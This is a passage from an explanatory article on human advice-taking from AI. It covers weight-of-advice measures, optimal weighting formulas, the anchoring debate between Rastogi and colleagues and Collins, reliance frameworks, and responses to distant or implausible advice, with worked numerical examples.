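The Osaka students' WOA of 0.59 for ChatGPT is higher than the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found for an algorithm, but this doesn't show that chatbots are more persuasive than simpler algorithms. The two experiments differed in their questions, participants and year, and in how far the advice was from people's first estimates. Logg and colleagues also clipped WOA to the range from 0 to 1, while Fu and Hanaki kept values outside it. Even very similar experiments can produce quite different averages. In three experiments from one 2014 paper in Bailey and colleagues' data, Dutch students forecast coffee sales, and their average WOAs were 0.51, 0.68 and 0.61.

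The ranking can even reverse within a single set of data. In the City Manager Game, the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, 69 people forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a city's grant programme. They played the game as part of a university course. The researchers had fixed the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), from an outside assistant ("personal AI") or from a human expert. Each participant had two rounds with each source. The researchers summarised the results both with a fitted weight, a form of regression weight, and with an average WOA:

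| Source named | Fitted weight (95% interval) | Average WOA |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI had the most influence by fitted weight but the least by average WOA. The rankings differ because the average counts every person equally, while the fitted weight depends mostly on the rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast. Suppose one person ignores advice 10 units from their initial forecast, and another moves 80 units towards advice 100 units away. Their WOAs are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The fitted weight is 0.79 because each WOA counts in proportion to the square of the distance, so the second person counts a hundred times as much as the first.

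Neither column reliably shows which source people trusted most. The intervals overlap widely, and none of the differences between the average WOAs is statistically significant. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order, each with the same forecasting tasks, so a difference could come from the tasks. Comparisons are most reliable when the label is assigned at random and the number stays the same, as in Logg and colleagues' photograph experiment.

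### Adding a second advisor

People who consult an AI often have advice from elsewhere as well. When participants in the City Manager Game saw forecasts from both AIs, the fitted weights were 0.35 on their own initial forecast, 0.37 on enterprise AI and 0.28 on personal AI. They gave their own forecast about a third of the weight, as they had with enterprise AI alone.

In these rounds the advice appeared automatically. In ten others, participants saw the personal AI's forecast only if they typed in a code within eight or ten seconds. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code, but in 20% of rounds with a ten-character code and eight seconds to type it. Twenty of the 69 never obtained it. An AI's influence on a group therefore depends on how many people consult it and how far those people move their estimates. If half the group consults it and gives it a weight of 0.28, its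 average weight across the group is 0.14.

The researchers also tested whether one advisor could cancel out another's error. In some rounds, they set the enterprise AI's forecast as far from the true figure as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the true figure was 500 and the personal AI forecast 560, the enterprise AI forecast 440. Participants did not know this, but anyone who averaged the two forecasts in these rounds would have been exactly right.

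Participants' average error was 24.9 with the offsetting advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The difference of about 5.5 has a 95% interval from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the offsetting may not have helped at all. It certainly didn't remove the error, and the formula for the final forecast explains why:

final error = (weight on own forecast × own initial error) + (weight on personal AI − weight on enterprise AI) × personal AI's error

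In the example, someone who initially forecast 540 and uses the fitted weights has a final error of 0.35 × 40 + (0.28 − 0.37) × 60, or 8.6. The first term remains because they keep some of their own error, and the second because they weight the two AIs unequally.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also derives how far an advisor should lean the other way when it can't be sure that the person will consult the AI. For each unit of the AI's error, the best offset is:

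offset = (1 + 1/r) × p × t / ((1 − p) × (1 + t)² + p)

Here p is the probability that the person consults the AI, r is the advisor's weight divided by the weight on the person's own forecast, and t is the AI's weight divided by the combined weight of the other two. The fitted weights give r as about 1.07 and t as about 0.39. Suppose the AI is 100 units too high and the person's own forecast is right. If the person is certain to consult the AI (p = 1), the advisor should give a figure about 75 units below the truth. If p is one half, the advisor's figure should be only about 26 units below. The person's final estimate is then about 13 units too low without the AI and 18 too high with it. If the advisor gave the true figure instead, the estimate would be exactly right without the AI and 28 units too high with it.

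The offset makes large errors smaller but introduces an error for people who didn't need the correction. It also requires an advisor that knows the true figure, or has a better estimate of it than the AI. In the experiment, the researchers knew the true figures and used them to set the offsetting forecasts.

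## Is moving towards the number a bias or a sensible use of information?

Moving 40% of the way towards an AI's number may be too far, not far enough or about right, depending on how accurate the AI is, how accurate the person is, and how often they make the same mistakes. With those three facts, one can calculate the weight of advice (WOA) that would make the person's final estimates as accurate as possible.

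### The best weight on advice

Let h be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and a the spread of the AI's. The spread is roughly the size of a typical error. Assume that neither tends to be too high or too low overall. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's and approaches 1 as the two increasingly err together.

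The person's final error is a weighted average of the two errors. If the advice gets a weight of w, the variance of the final error (its spread squared) is:

(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

This is smallest when:

best w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

Suppose a buyer's valuations of flats are typically off by $20,000 and an AI's by $10,000, so that h is 20 and a is 10, in thousands of dollars. If their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the AI's number is 400/500, or 0.8. A buyer with a WOA of 0.4 gives it half that weight, and their final estimates are typically off by $12,600, compared with $8,900 at the best weight. Adopting the AI's number outright would reduce the buyer's typical error to $10,000.

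If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight rises to (400 − 100)/(500 − 200), or 1. At that weight, the buyer's own estimate adds nothing, because its errors no longer partly cancel out the AI's. When r is greater than a/h, the best weight is above 1. The buyer then makes the same mistakes as the AI, but larger, so if the buyer's estimate is above the AI's, the true price is probably lower than both.

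When the person is more accurate than the AI, the best weight on the AI's estimate falls as their errors become more correlated. If the person's typical error (h) is 10 and the AI's (a) is 20, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 0.2 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0 when their correlation is 0.5.

Whether a WOA of 0.4 is too high or too low therefore depends on the errors of both the advisor and the person advised. If their errors are unrelated, 0.4 is ideal when the advisor's typical error is about 22% larger than the person's own. Yaniv's students gave advice a weight of 0.27. They were slightly less accurate than their advisors, so the ideal weight was about 0.56 if the errors were unrelated, and slightly higher if they were correlated.

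The formula gives the best single weight to use across many questions, but some answers deserve a different weight. If a buyer learns that the AI has the wrong floor area for a flat, that valuation deserves less weight than usual. The formula also requires three numbers that people rarely know.

### Misjudging who is more accurate

In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) work out what happens when people have to guess how accurate they are compared with their advisor. They assume the two estimates have unrelated errors, so the best weight is h²/(h² + a²). They then compare three strategies: weighting the estimates by perceived accuracy, averaging them equally, and choosing whichever seems better.

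In the example of the flats, the variance of the AI's errors is a quarter of the variance of the buyer's. A buyer who overrates their own relative accuracy threefold believes it is three quarters, and one who overrates it sixfold believes it is one and a half times as large. Bednarik and Schultze's formulas give these spreads for the final estimates:

| How much the buyer overrates their relative accuracy | Weight given to the AI | Spread when weighting | Spread when averaging | Spread when choosing |
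|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.80 | $8,900 | $11,200 | $10,000 |
| Threefold | 0.57 | $10,300 | $11,200 | $10,000 |
| Sixfold | 0.40 | $12,600 | $11,200 | $20,000 |

Weighting gets gradually worse as the buyer's misjudgment grows. If the buyer instead chooses one estimate, misjudgment adds no error until they wrongly conclude that their own is better, and then the spread doubles. Bednarik and Schultze find that imperfect weighting beats averaging when the judge and advisor differ at least moderately in accuracy and the judge has a rough idea of the difference. For instance, if the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, weighting is still better when the judge misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction. Averaging is safer when the difference is small or hard to detect.

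A buyer with a WOA of 0.4 acts as if they overrate their own relative accuracy sixfold, but they may not believe this. People may be using a much simpler rule. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* concludes that people average their own judgments with a machine's. In the example, equal averaging gives the AI less weight than it deserves, but the buyer can do it without knowing how accurate they or the AI are.

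### Anchoring bias or trust in the AI?

Researchers sometimes describe movement towards an AI's answer as bias without comparing it with the ideal amount of movement. *Stuck on Suggestions* interprets an average weight of about 0.5 on the AI's answer as moderate anchoring, although this weight would be close to ideal if the AI were about as accurate as the pathologists.

Rastogi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deciding fast and slow* that "anchoring bias" stops people from exploring alternatives to an AI's answer. Collins (2025) describes their two experiments in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* and rejects the label.

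In both experiments, online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using facts about each student and a model's prediction. In the first, they began with 15 training examples and saw the correct answer after each one. The researchers told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose training examples to match that figure, but the model was only 66.5% accurate on the full set of test cases. For the 36 trials after training, the researchers reversed eight of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%.

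Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time would reduce anchoring by giving workers 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction. Those with 25 seconds disagreed with the reversed predictions more often. According to Collins, the effect barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model without three useful facts that the workers could see, including how many hours each student studied. They again told workers that the model was 85% accurate, though its accuracy on the main task was around 60%. One group worked without the model. The other groups saw its predictions and had either a fixed 18 seconds per case or a limit that switched between 10 and 25 seconds, sometimes depending on the model's confidence. When the model was wrong, people working alone were more accurate than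 people who saw its predictions. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring does harm.

Collins replies that any use of advice would produce this result. To do as well as people working alone when the model was wrong, workers would have had to ignore it completely in those cases, but they didn't know when it was wrong. When the model was right, the groups that saw its predictions did much better than people working alone. Overall, all the groups performed about equally well, as one would expect if the model was about as accurate as they were.

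A calculation supports this part of the reply. Suppose a worker who is right 60% of the time believes that the model is right 85% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to the worker's own. The chance that the model is right and the worker wrong is 0.85 × 0.4, or 0.34, and the chance of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.6, or 0.09, so when the two disagree, the worker should expect the model to be right 79% of the time. If the model's accuracy is really 60%, it is right in only half of the disagreements. Workers who followed it lost accuracy because they had believed what the researchers told them about the model's accuracy.

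The effect of time is also consistent with both bias and sensible use of the number. Workers with 25 seconds can study the student's record more closely, which improves their own judgments and gives them good reason to rely on the model less. The same ambiguity affects *Stuck on Suggestions*, which found that pathologists gave the AI's estimates more weight under time pressure and interpreted this as stronger anchoring.

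But Collins's reply does not rule out that the workers were anchored. Someone who drifts towards the model's answer without meaning to can give the same response as someone who deliberately trusts it. The workers also gave only labels, so one who went from 90% to 60% sure of a pass after seeing "fail" would still have answered "pass". Collins points out that the researchers could observe only disagreement with the model, so they couldn't tell whether workers adjusted away from its answer or deferred to it unless there was a clear reason not to.

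Collins also claims more broadly that people usually stay too far from an algorithm's answer. One piece of evidence is an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2018), in which some participants chose to use a model's forecasts and could then alter them. Collins reanalysed the data and found that participants who could change ten forecasts as they liked made them worse on average, while those who could adjust forecasts only by a limited amount made no difference to their accuracy. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. This is weaker support, because the same result can occur when people give a good AI too little weight or when they give too much weight to an AI that is worse than they are.

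### Advice that people know is useless

Anchoring is easier to identify when the advice is useless and the judge knows it, because the best weight is then 0.

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments with the judge-advisor system. Judges made their own estimates, then received advice that was described to them as useless, and still moved their estimates towards it. Some judges might have disbelieved the description and used the advice on purpose, but the movement remained after the researchers controlled for deliberate use. This is the strongest evidence that advice can work as an anchor, because the judges already had their own estimates and had no reason to use the advice.

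The researchers also found that this anchoring was independent of the quality of the advice. If so, it adds about the same weight to good advice as to useless advice. For example, if anchoring adds 0.1, a buyer who deliberately gives the more accurate AI from the earlier example a weight of 0.3 ends up at 0.4, and the spread of their final errors falls from $14,300 to $12,600. Here the bias makes up for some of the egocentric discounting. But if the number is random and $200,000 above the buyer's estimate, the same bias raises the estimate by $20,000.

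An earlier dissertation by one of the researchers, Schultze's (2010) *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), is closer to the case of a faulty machine. Judges saw what they believed were random numbers generated by a computer, described as having no validity. They gave a lot of weight to advice from supposedly competent advisors, but they didn't manage to ignore the random numbers completely.

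Hütter and Fiedler (2019), in *Advice taking under uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of influence more directly by presenting the same information either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor in four experiments. People gave the arbitrary anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still affected their final judgments. How far people moved was related to their confidence when they thought the number was advice, but not when they thought it was arbitrary, which suggests that they did not secretly consider the arbitrary numbers informative. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to a human or a computer.

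Judges show a similar pattern. *The debiasing paradox*, a study of how courts in China and America rule on certain investment contracts, reviews earlier research on sentencing. In one experiment, a dice roll affected the sentences judges chose. A meta-analysis of 45 legal experiments found that relevant anchors, such as a prosecutor's demand, have larger effects than irrelevant ones. The extra effect of relevant anchors could come from sensible use of information, but the effect of the dice could not, because a dice roll has no bearing on the case.

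People can also fail to discount advice because it comes with evidence that looks relevant. In *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice* (Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues, 2019), participants estimated health risks, such as the probability that a drug addict has HIV, with advice from experts. Participants read how the experts had drawn the samples behind their advice. Some samples were seriously biased, but advice based on them still strongly affected participants' estimates, even when participants believed it was invalid and even after the researchers had fully explained what was wrong with it.

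Fiedler and colleagues call this metacognitive myopia, meaning that people are good at taking in information but bad at checking whether they should use it. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter asked 159 people to estimate the cost of building a house from two construction firms' price quotations, some of which were invalid. People tried to process the invalid quotations and then correct for them, instead of ignoring them. To correct properly, they would have had to know how far the quotations had already moved their estimates.

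### Why would a useless number have any effect?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for anchoring, and these make different predictions about advice from an AI.

The oldest explanation for anchoring is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, adjust away from it and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is usually too close to the anchor. A buyer who thinks a flat could be worth anything from $580,000 to $680,000 and starts from an AI's $750,000 would stop near $680,000. Because adjusting takes effort, this explanation predicts that people will stay closer to the AI's number when they are tired or in a hurry. It also predicts that people who start from their own estimate will stay too close to it and too far from the AI's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring on one's own estimate among the possible causes of egocentric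 discounting, the tendency to give advice less weight than one's own opinion. But *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) reports that studies comparing the explanations have found more support for two others: people know the reasons for their own estimates but not the advisor's, and they wrongly believe that their own estimates are better.

Recent tests have not supported the insufficient adjustment theory. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned it into a formal model and tested whether people with less time end up closer to the anchor. Their four studies, with 898 participants, did not find this effect. Anchoring disappeared in two of the studies, where participants answered on a visual scale or chose between two options so that they could respond faster. The researchers recommend discarding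 the current version of the model, though they still think that some theory of adjustment is the most promising approach. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an earlier finding that mentally depleted people adjust less, but reports that grogginess after being woken at night did not make anchoring stronger.

A second theory is selective accessibility. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* explains that people treat the anchor as a plausible hypothesis and recall knowledge consistent with it, so they base their estimate on a biased sample of what they know. A buyer who wonders whether a flat could be worth $750,000 thinks of the high ceilings and the nearby park, but not the noisy road. If this theory is right, an AI's number would affect the buyer's reasons as well as their estimate, and thinking of reasons why the AI might be wrong should help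 reduce the effect.

Schultze's dissertation supports this theory when the advice is useless. It attributes the judges' movement partly to selective activation of relevant knowledge and partly to misjudging how valid the advice was. However, Harris and colleagues (2019) reported failures to replicate one of the theory's key results.

According to the scale distortion theory of Frederick and Mochon (2012), the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After considering $750,000, a buyer may feel that $600,000 is low and name a higher figure without having changed their mind about the flat. If this is right, an AI's number could change people's estimates in dollars or percentages but have little effect on what they do. This would fit the Iowa physicians, whose estimates shifted with the anchor while their treatment plans did not. It would also mean that researchers overstate the harm when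 they measure only the estimates.

People may also stay near an anchor because more accuracy isn't worth the effort. Collins cites Griffiths and colleagues (2015), who argue that anchoring and adjustment can be "resource-rational", or optimal once one accounts for the effort of thinking. In the example of the flats, a buyer who adopts the AI's number without making an estimate has a typical error of $10,000, compared with $8,900 for the best combination. Someone who is only browsing may well accept the extra $1,100 of error to save time. If this explanation is right, people should think harder when the stakes are higher or when they know the AI is unreliable. It fits the wheel of fortune less well, because paying people for accuracy made no difference there.

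People anchor on useless numbers in many experiments. The causes are much less certain, and so is any prediction about how to prevent anchoring.

### Relying too much or on the wrong advice

People can give an AI the right amount of weight on average and still use it badly, if they trust it when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this problem from relying on the AI too much or too little.

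Guo and colleagues argue that a common definition of appropriate reliance, accepting an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, leads to contradictions. If people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But researchers often find that most of these people's mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which the researchers call overreliance.

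Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that someone goes with the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They then compare four scores:

- The baseline is what one would score by always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees all the available information and picks the recommendation that is more likely to be right in each case.
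- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.
- The participants' actual score is usually the lowest of these, though it can exceed the baseline.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline.

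Suppose a person and an AI give different yes-or-no answers in 100 cases. The AI is right in 90% of the 50 cases with clear records and 30% of the 50 with messy records. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers, which is the baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only when the records are clear and gets 80 correct answers (45 + 35).

Suppose the person follows the AI in 70 of the 100 cases. At that rate, they could get at most 72 right, by following it in all 50 clear cases and 20 messy ones. If they ignore the records and follow it 70% of the time in both groups, they get only 54 right. The reliance loss is (80 − 72)/20, or 0.4, and the discrimination loss is (72 − 54)/20, or 0.9. Teaching this person to trust the AI less would not help by itself. If they followed it in 50 cases, the ideal number, but chose those cases at random, they would get only 50 right.

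Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

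In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake hotel reviews that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using the human judgments. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw a heatmap explaining its answer, but a smaller discrimination loss.

The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), is closest to numerical advice, because people estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again as well as answering yes or no. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, and others saw it only after making their own prediction. Those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

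Collins noticed that in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, whenever a change in the procedure made workers less likely to follow the model's wrong predictions, it also made them less likely to follow the correct ones. Discrimination also helps to explain this, because the changes affected how much workers relied on the model without making them better at telling when to do so.

The framework covers only choices between the human's recommendation and the AI's. Guo and colleagues leave numerical advice, where people can settle on a value between the two, to future work. The best-weight formula suggests a way to extend the framework. Suppose the buyer's errors still have a spread of $20,000 and are unrelated to the AI's. For ordinary flats, the AI's spread is $10,000, so its best weight is 0.8. For unusual flats, which are half of the total, the AI's spread is $40,000, so its best weight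 is 0.2. A buyer who uses these weights has an overall error spread of about $14,100, while one who always gives the AI a weight of 0.5 has a spread of about $17,700. Both buyers have an average WOA of 0.5, so that average alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To find out how much of people's movement towards an AI's number is anchoring, researchers would have to compare useful and useless advice from the same AI. Participants could value a set of flats twice. Before the second estimate, one group would see the AI's valuation of each flat and learn how accurate the AI typically is. A second group would see the AI's valuation of a different flat, picked at random, and learn that it has nothing to do with the one they are valuing. A third group would see no number, since reconsidering an estimate can bring people closer to the truth, and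 so to a good AI's valuation, without any advice.

The researchers would choose useless numbers that were typically as far from people's first estimates as the AI's real valuations are. They could then describe every number truthfully, which would avoid the problem of the false 85% figure. They would also ask participants whether they had used the numbers on purpose, to check whether the second group believed the description.

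The second group's WOA would measure anchoring. Subtracting it from the first group's WOA would give a rough estimate of deliberate use, if anchoring is equally strong for good and useless advice, as Schultze and colleagues found. The researchers could then compare the first group's WOA with the best weight, calculated from the actual errors. If WOA was 0.1 for useless numbers and 0.5 for the AI's valuations, and the best weight was 0.8, people would be anchoring but still giving the AI too little weight. That would confirm both Rastogi and colleagues' claim that anchoring occurs and Collins's claim that people should move further.

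No experiment appears to have made this comparison with people receiving AI advice, though *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* made a similar one with language models as the subjects. The closest experiments with people are Hütter and Fiedler's, but they did not test an AI of known accuracy.

In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (2026), Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues asked 273 people to estimate teams' chances of winning 70 matches at the 2024 Olympics. For each match, participants saw either no advice or a probability labelled as coming from an AI or an expert. The researchers had set these probabilities above or below a realistic value derived from betting odds, and the high and low versions differed by about 15 percentage points on average. They treat the size of the anchoring effect as a measure of how relevant people consider the source.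 But nobody saw a probability that they knew to be useless, so we can't tell from this design how much of the effect would have occurred without any trust in the source.

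## Does the pull survive when the number is extreme or implausible?

An AI's number can be far from a person's own estimate, far from the truth, or outside the range of possible answers. Suppose a flat is worth $600,000. A buyer who thinks it is worth $1,100,000 will find an AI's accurate valuation of $610,000 absurdly low. A buyer who thinks it is worth $1,050,000 will find a valuation of $1,100,000 plausible, because both figures are too high by similar amounts. Even someone who knows nothing about the flat can reject a valuation of minus $40,000.

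The harm a number can do depends on how far it is from the truth. People can't see that distance when they get the advice, but they can see how far the number is from their own estimate, and sometimes they can tell that it is impossible. Bad numbers will lose their pull only if people respond strongly enough to these clues.

### Advice far from one's own estimate

In 2004, Yaniv reported two experiments in which students estimated the dates of historical events and then saw advice that was near their own estimate, far from it, or in between. The students gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments* (2007), class this as an egocentric effect, like the general tendency to favour one's own opinion.

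*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* questions this account. Yaniv used only three categories of distance, which could not show whether the weight of advice (WOA) rose or fell within a category. The paper's six experiments, with 344 participants in all, mostly varied the distance in small steps.

In the first experiment, 27 students estimated 60 distances between European capitals. A computer generated the advice by raising or lowering each student's own first estimate by between 5% and 75%, but the students believed it came from an earlier participant who had ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy. A student who guessed 1,000 km could see advice as low as 250 km or as high as 1,750 km. In later experiments, participants estimated the calories in foods and the dates of events in German history, and some of these experiments included advice up to 150%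 above the first estimate.

WOA was low for very near advice, rose to a peak when the advice was about 64% away, and then fell slowly. The curve that the researchers fitted to all six experiments gives roughly these values:

| Distance of the advice from the first estimate | WOA | Movement, as a share of the first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 5% |
| 64% | 0.32 | 20% |
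| 100% | 0.31 | 31% |
| 150% | 0.27 | 40% |

The rise is much better established than the fall. WOA rose with distance up to the peak in all six experiments. Beyond the peak, the decline was statistically significant in three of them, and it was not significant in the combined data.

Near advice got little weight mainly because people often left their estimates unchanged. In the first experiment, they kept their estimates about 80% of the time when the advice was closest. This share dropped quickly as the distance grew, then levelled off. In the third experiment, it levelled off at about 20% for an advisor with a good ranking and nearly twice that for an advisor who had ranked 78th. Ignoring near advice makes little difference in most tasks, since adopting a number 5% away changes the answer by only 5%.

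### Two models of distance

Sherif and Hovland developed social judgment theory in 1961 to explain how attitudes change. It predicts that people change their minds most when a message differs moderately from their existing view. A message close to that view leaves little to change, while a very different one falls outside what they will accept. If this also holds for advice, people should adjust their estimates more as the advice gets further away, and then less once it is too far.

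A simple version of the theory is:

movement = 0.5 × distance − 0.0025 × distance²

with both quantities in percent of the first estimate. Movement reaches its maximum of 25% when the advice is 100% away, and returns to zero when the advice is 200% away. Dividing by distance gives a WOA of 0.5 − 0.0025 × distance, which falls in a straight line. This is the pattern that Yaniv's three categories seemed to show.

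The rival stimulus-response model treats the gap between the advice and the first estimate as a stimulus to revise. A larger gap is a stronger stimulus, so it always moves people further. But people may become less sensitive as the gap grows, as they do with bright lights and loud noises. If movement grew with the square root of the gap, for instance, quadrupling the gap would double the movement and halve WOA.

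Both models can therefore explain a falling WOA. To also explain why people give little weight to advice close to their own estimate, the researchers add a "region of practical equivalence" to each model. Within this range, people treat the advice as the same as their own answer. Someone who guessed 1,000 km may see 1,040 km as agreement.

The models make different predictions about absolute movement, and the data fit the stimulus-response model better. In all six experiments, people moved their estimates further on average when the advice was further away. The increase was nearly linear in most experiments. In the sixth, it slowed noticeably at large distances, but movement did not fall.

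These results do not show what happens beyond 150%. If the fitted curve continued, movement would peak when the advice is about 200% away and fall to zero at about 380%, but a curve that keeps rising could also fit the data. The researchers acknowledge that they might have seen a decline at greater distances.

The researchers also tried to keep the advice believable. In the first experiment, whenever the computer would have produced a distance below 25 km or above 7,500 km, it showed a random number from a realistic range instead, and the researchers discarded the answer. For distances above 75%, they used only advice that was too high, because very low figures would have looked unrealistic. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about distance but little about impossible numbers.

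In a persuasion experiment by Bochner and Insko (1966) that Yaniv and Milyavsky describe, participants read a message recommending between zero and eight hours of sleep per night. As the number fell, people moved a smaller share of the way towards it, thought of more counterarguments and became more inclined to disparage the source. But a smaller share of a larger gap can be just as big a shift. Someone who favours eight hours would end up at 6.4 by moving either 40% of the way towards four or 20% of the way towards zero.

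### Distance from an AI's rating

Lee and colleagues examined the distance between the advice and people's own estimates in two experiments on credit ratings. They asked 257 business students in South Korea to rate 30 companies each on a scale from 1 to 20, using facts such as total assets and annual sales. A machine-learning system with the same facts then gave its own rating. Participants had to say whether they wanted to accept the advice, and only those who said yes could revise their rating. In the second experiment, they had also seen the company's rating from the previous year.

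Participants chose to revise their rating in 2,520 of 7,710 cases. Each additional point between their rating and the AI's raised the probability of revising by about 7 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 in the second. But those who did revise tended to move a smaller share of the way toward the AI's rating when the gap was larger. Each additional point lowered that share by about 0.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 1.4 in the second.

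Lee and colleagues call this behaviour paradoxical, but distance raises the share of people who revise much more than it lowers the share of the gap they cover. Suppose that when the AI is two points away, a third of people revise and cover 60% of the gap. The average weight across everyone is 0.2, and the average movement is 0.4 points. With the first experiment's figures, about 54% would revise when the AI is five points away, covering just over 59% of the gap. The average weight would rise to 0.32 and the average movement to 1.6 points. With the second experiment's figures, the average weight would still rise, to about 0.27.

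This response to distance was probably reasonable. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so a large disagreement was more likely to mean that the participant was wrong. The scale ran from 1 to 20, so the AI also could not give an impossible rating.

### Why a falling weight may not protect people

Extreme advice can make an estimate worse even when a person gives it much less weight than moderate advice. Suppose the true answer is 200 and the person's first estimate is 180. Advice of 240 with a WOA of 0.5 moves the estimate to 210, which reduces the error from 20 to 10. Advice of 600 with a WOA of only 0.2 moves it to 264, which raises the error from 20 to 64.

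Advice of 600 is seven times as far from 180 as advice of 240 is. To end up at 210 again, the person would have to give it a seventh of the weight, or about 0.07. In the six experiments, the weight on distant advice fell far more slowly than this. When the distance more than doubled, from 64% to 150%, the fitted WOA fell by about a sixth.

How quickly the weight should fall depends on what kinds of mistakes the AI makes. If its errors and the person's follow the usual bell curve with fixed spreads, the best weight is the same at every distance. In the earlier example of a buyer whose valuations are typically off by $20,000 and an AI whose valuations are typically off by $10,000, that weight is 0.8. But suppose that 5% of the AI's valuations are botched, perhaps because it has the wrong floor area, and that these are typically off by $200,000. The further the AI's number is from the buyer's,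 the more likely it is to be one of these:

| Gap between the AI's number and the buyer's | Chance that the valuation is botched | Best weight | Best movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1% | 0.79 | $16,000 |
| $60,000 | 17% | 0.67 | $40,000 |
| $80,000 | 77% | 0.20 | $16,000 |
| $150,000 | Almost 100% | 0.01 | $1,500 |

As the gap widens, the best amount to move rises and then falls almost to zero, the same pattern social judgment theory predicts for people's actual movement. A buyer who always moves 30% of the way would do quite well when the gap is small, but in the last row would move $45,000, thirty times the best amount.

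The students in the six experiments were not necessarily being unreasonable. Their advice came from a formula applied to their own estimates, so there was no real advisor whose errors could be used to calculate the best weight for the advice. The researchers make the same point, and they leave it to later work to determine how people should respond to the distance between advice and their own estimates. But if an AI occasionally makes enormous errors, responding as the students did would give people little protection.

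People with several advisors can also drop the opinions that look wrong. Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students two, four or eight other students' estimates of when each of 24 events happened. When revising their answers, the students tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own, which the researchers call egocentric trimming.

Egocentric trimming works well for people who start out roughly right. Suppose again that the truth is 200. A person who estimated 180 hears 190, 210 and 600, drops the 600 and averages the rest, which gives 193. If the person had estimated 600 and heard 180, 190 and 210, they would drop the 180 and get 333. Dropping the opinion furthest from the group's consensus would give 193 in both cases, and Yaniv and Milyavsky conclude that this kind of trimming can improve accuracy. A person who has only their own estimate and one AI's number has no consensus to use.

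### Numbers that could not be true

Some anchoring experiments have used numbers that nobody could take seriously. Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), asked students at the University of Würzburg whether various quantities were higher or lower than a given number, and then asked for their own estimates. The instructions explained that the researchers had picked the numbers at random. Some numbers were plausible, and others were not:

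| Quantity | True value used in the study | Plausible anchors | Implausible anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a whale | 33 m | 21 m and 49 m | 0.2 m and 900 m |
| Length of the river Elbe | 1,165 km | 550 km and 890 km | 25 km and 45,000 km |
| Gandhi's age | 78 | 64 and 79 | 9 and 140 |
| Average winter temperature in the Antarctic | −68°C | −43°C and −17°C | −210°C and 45°C |

The implausible anchors still shifted estimates. Across eight questions and 67 students, the estimates that followed high and low anchors differed by 0.17 standard deviations when the anchors were plausible and by 0.42 when they were implausible. The gap between these effects fell just short of statistical significance, so it is safest to conclude that implausible anchors pulled at least as strongly as plausible ones. Strack and Mussweiler mention that Chapman and Johnson (1994) had obtained similar results.

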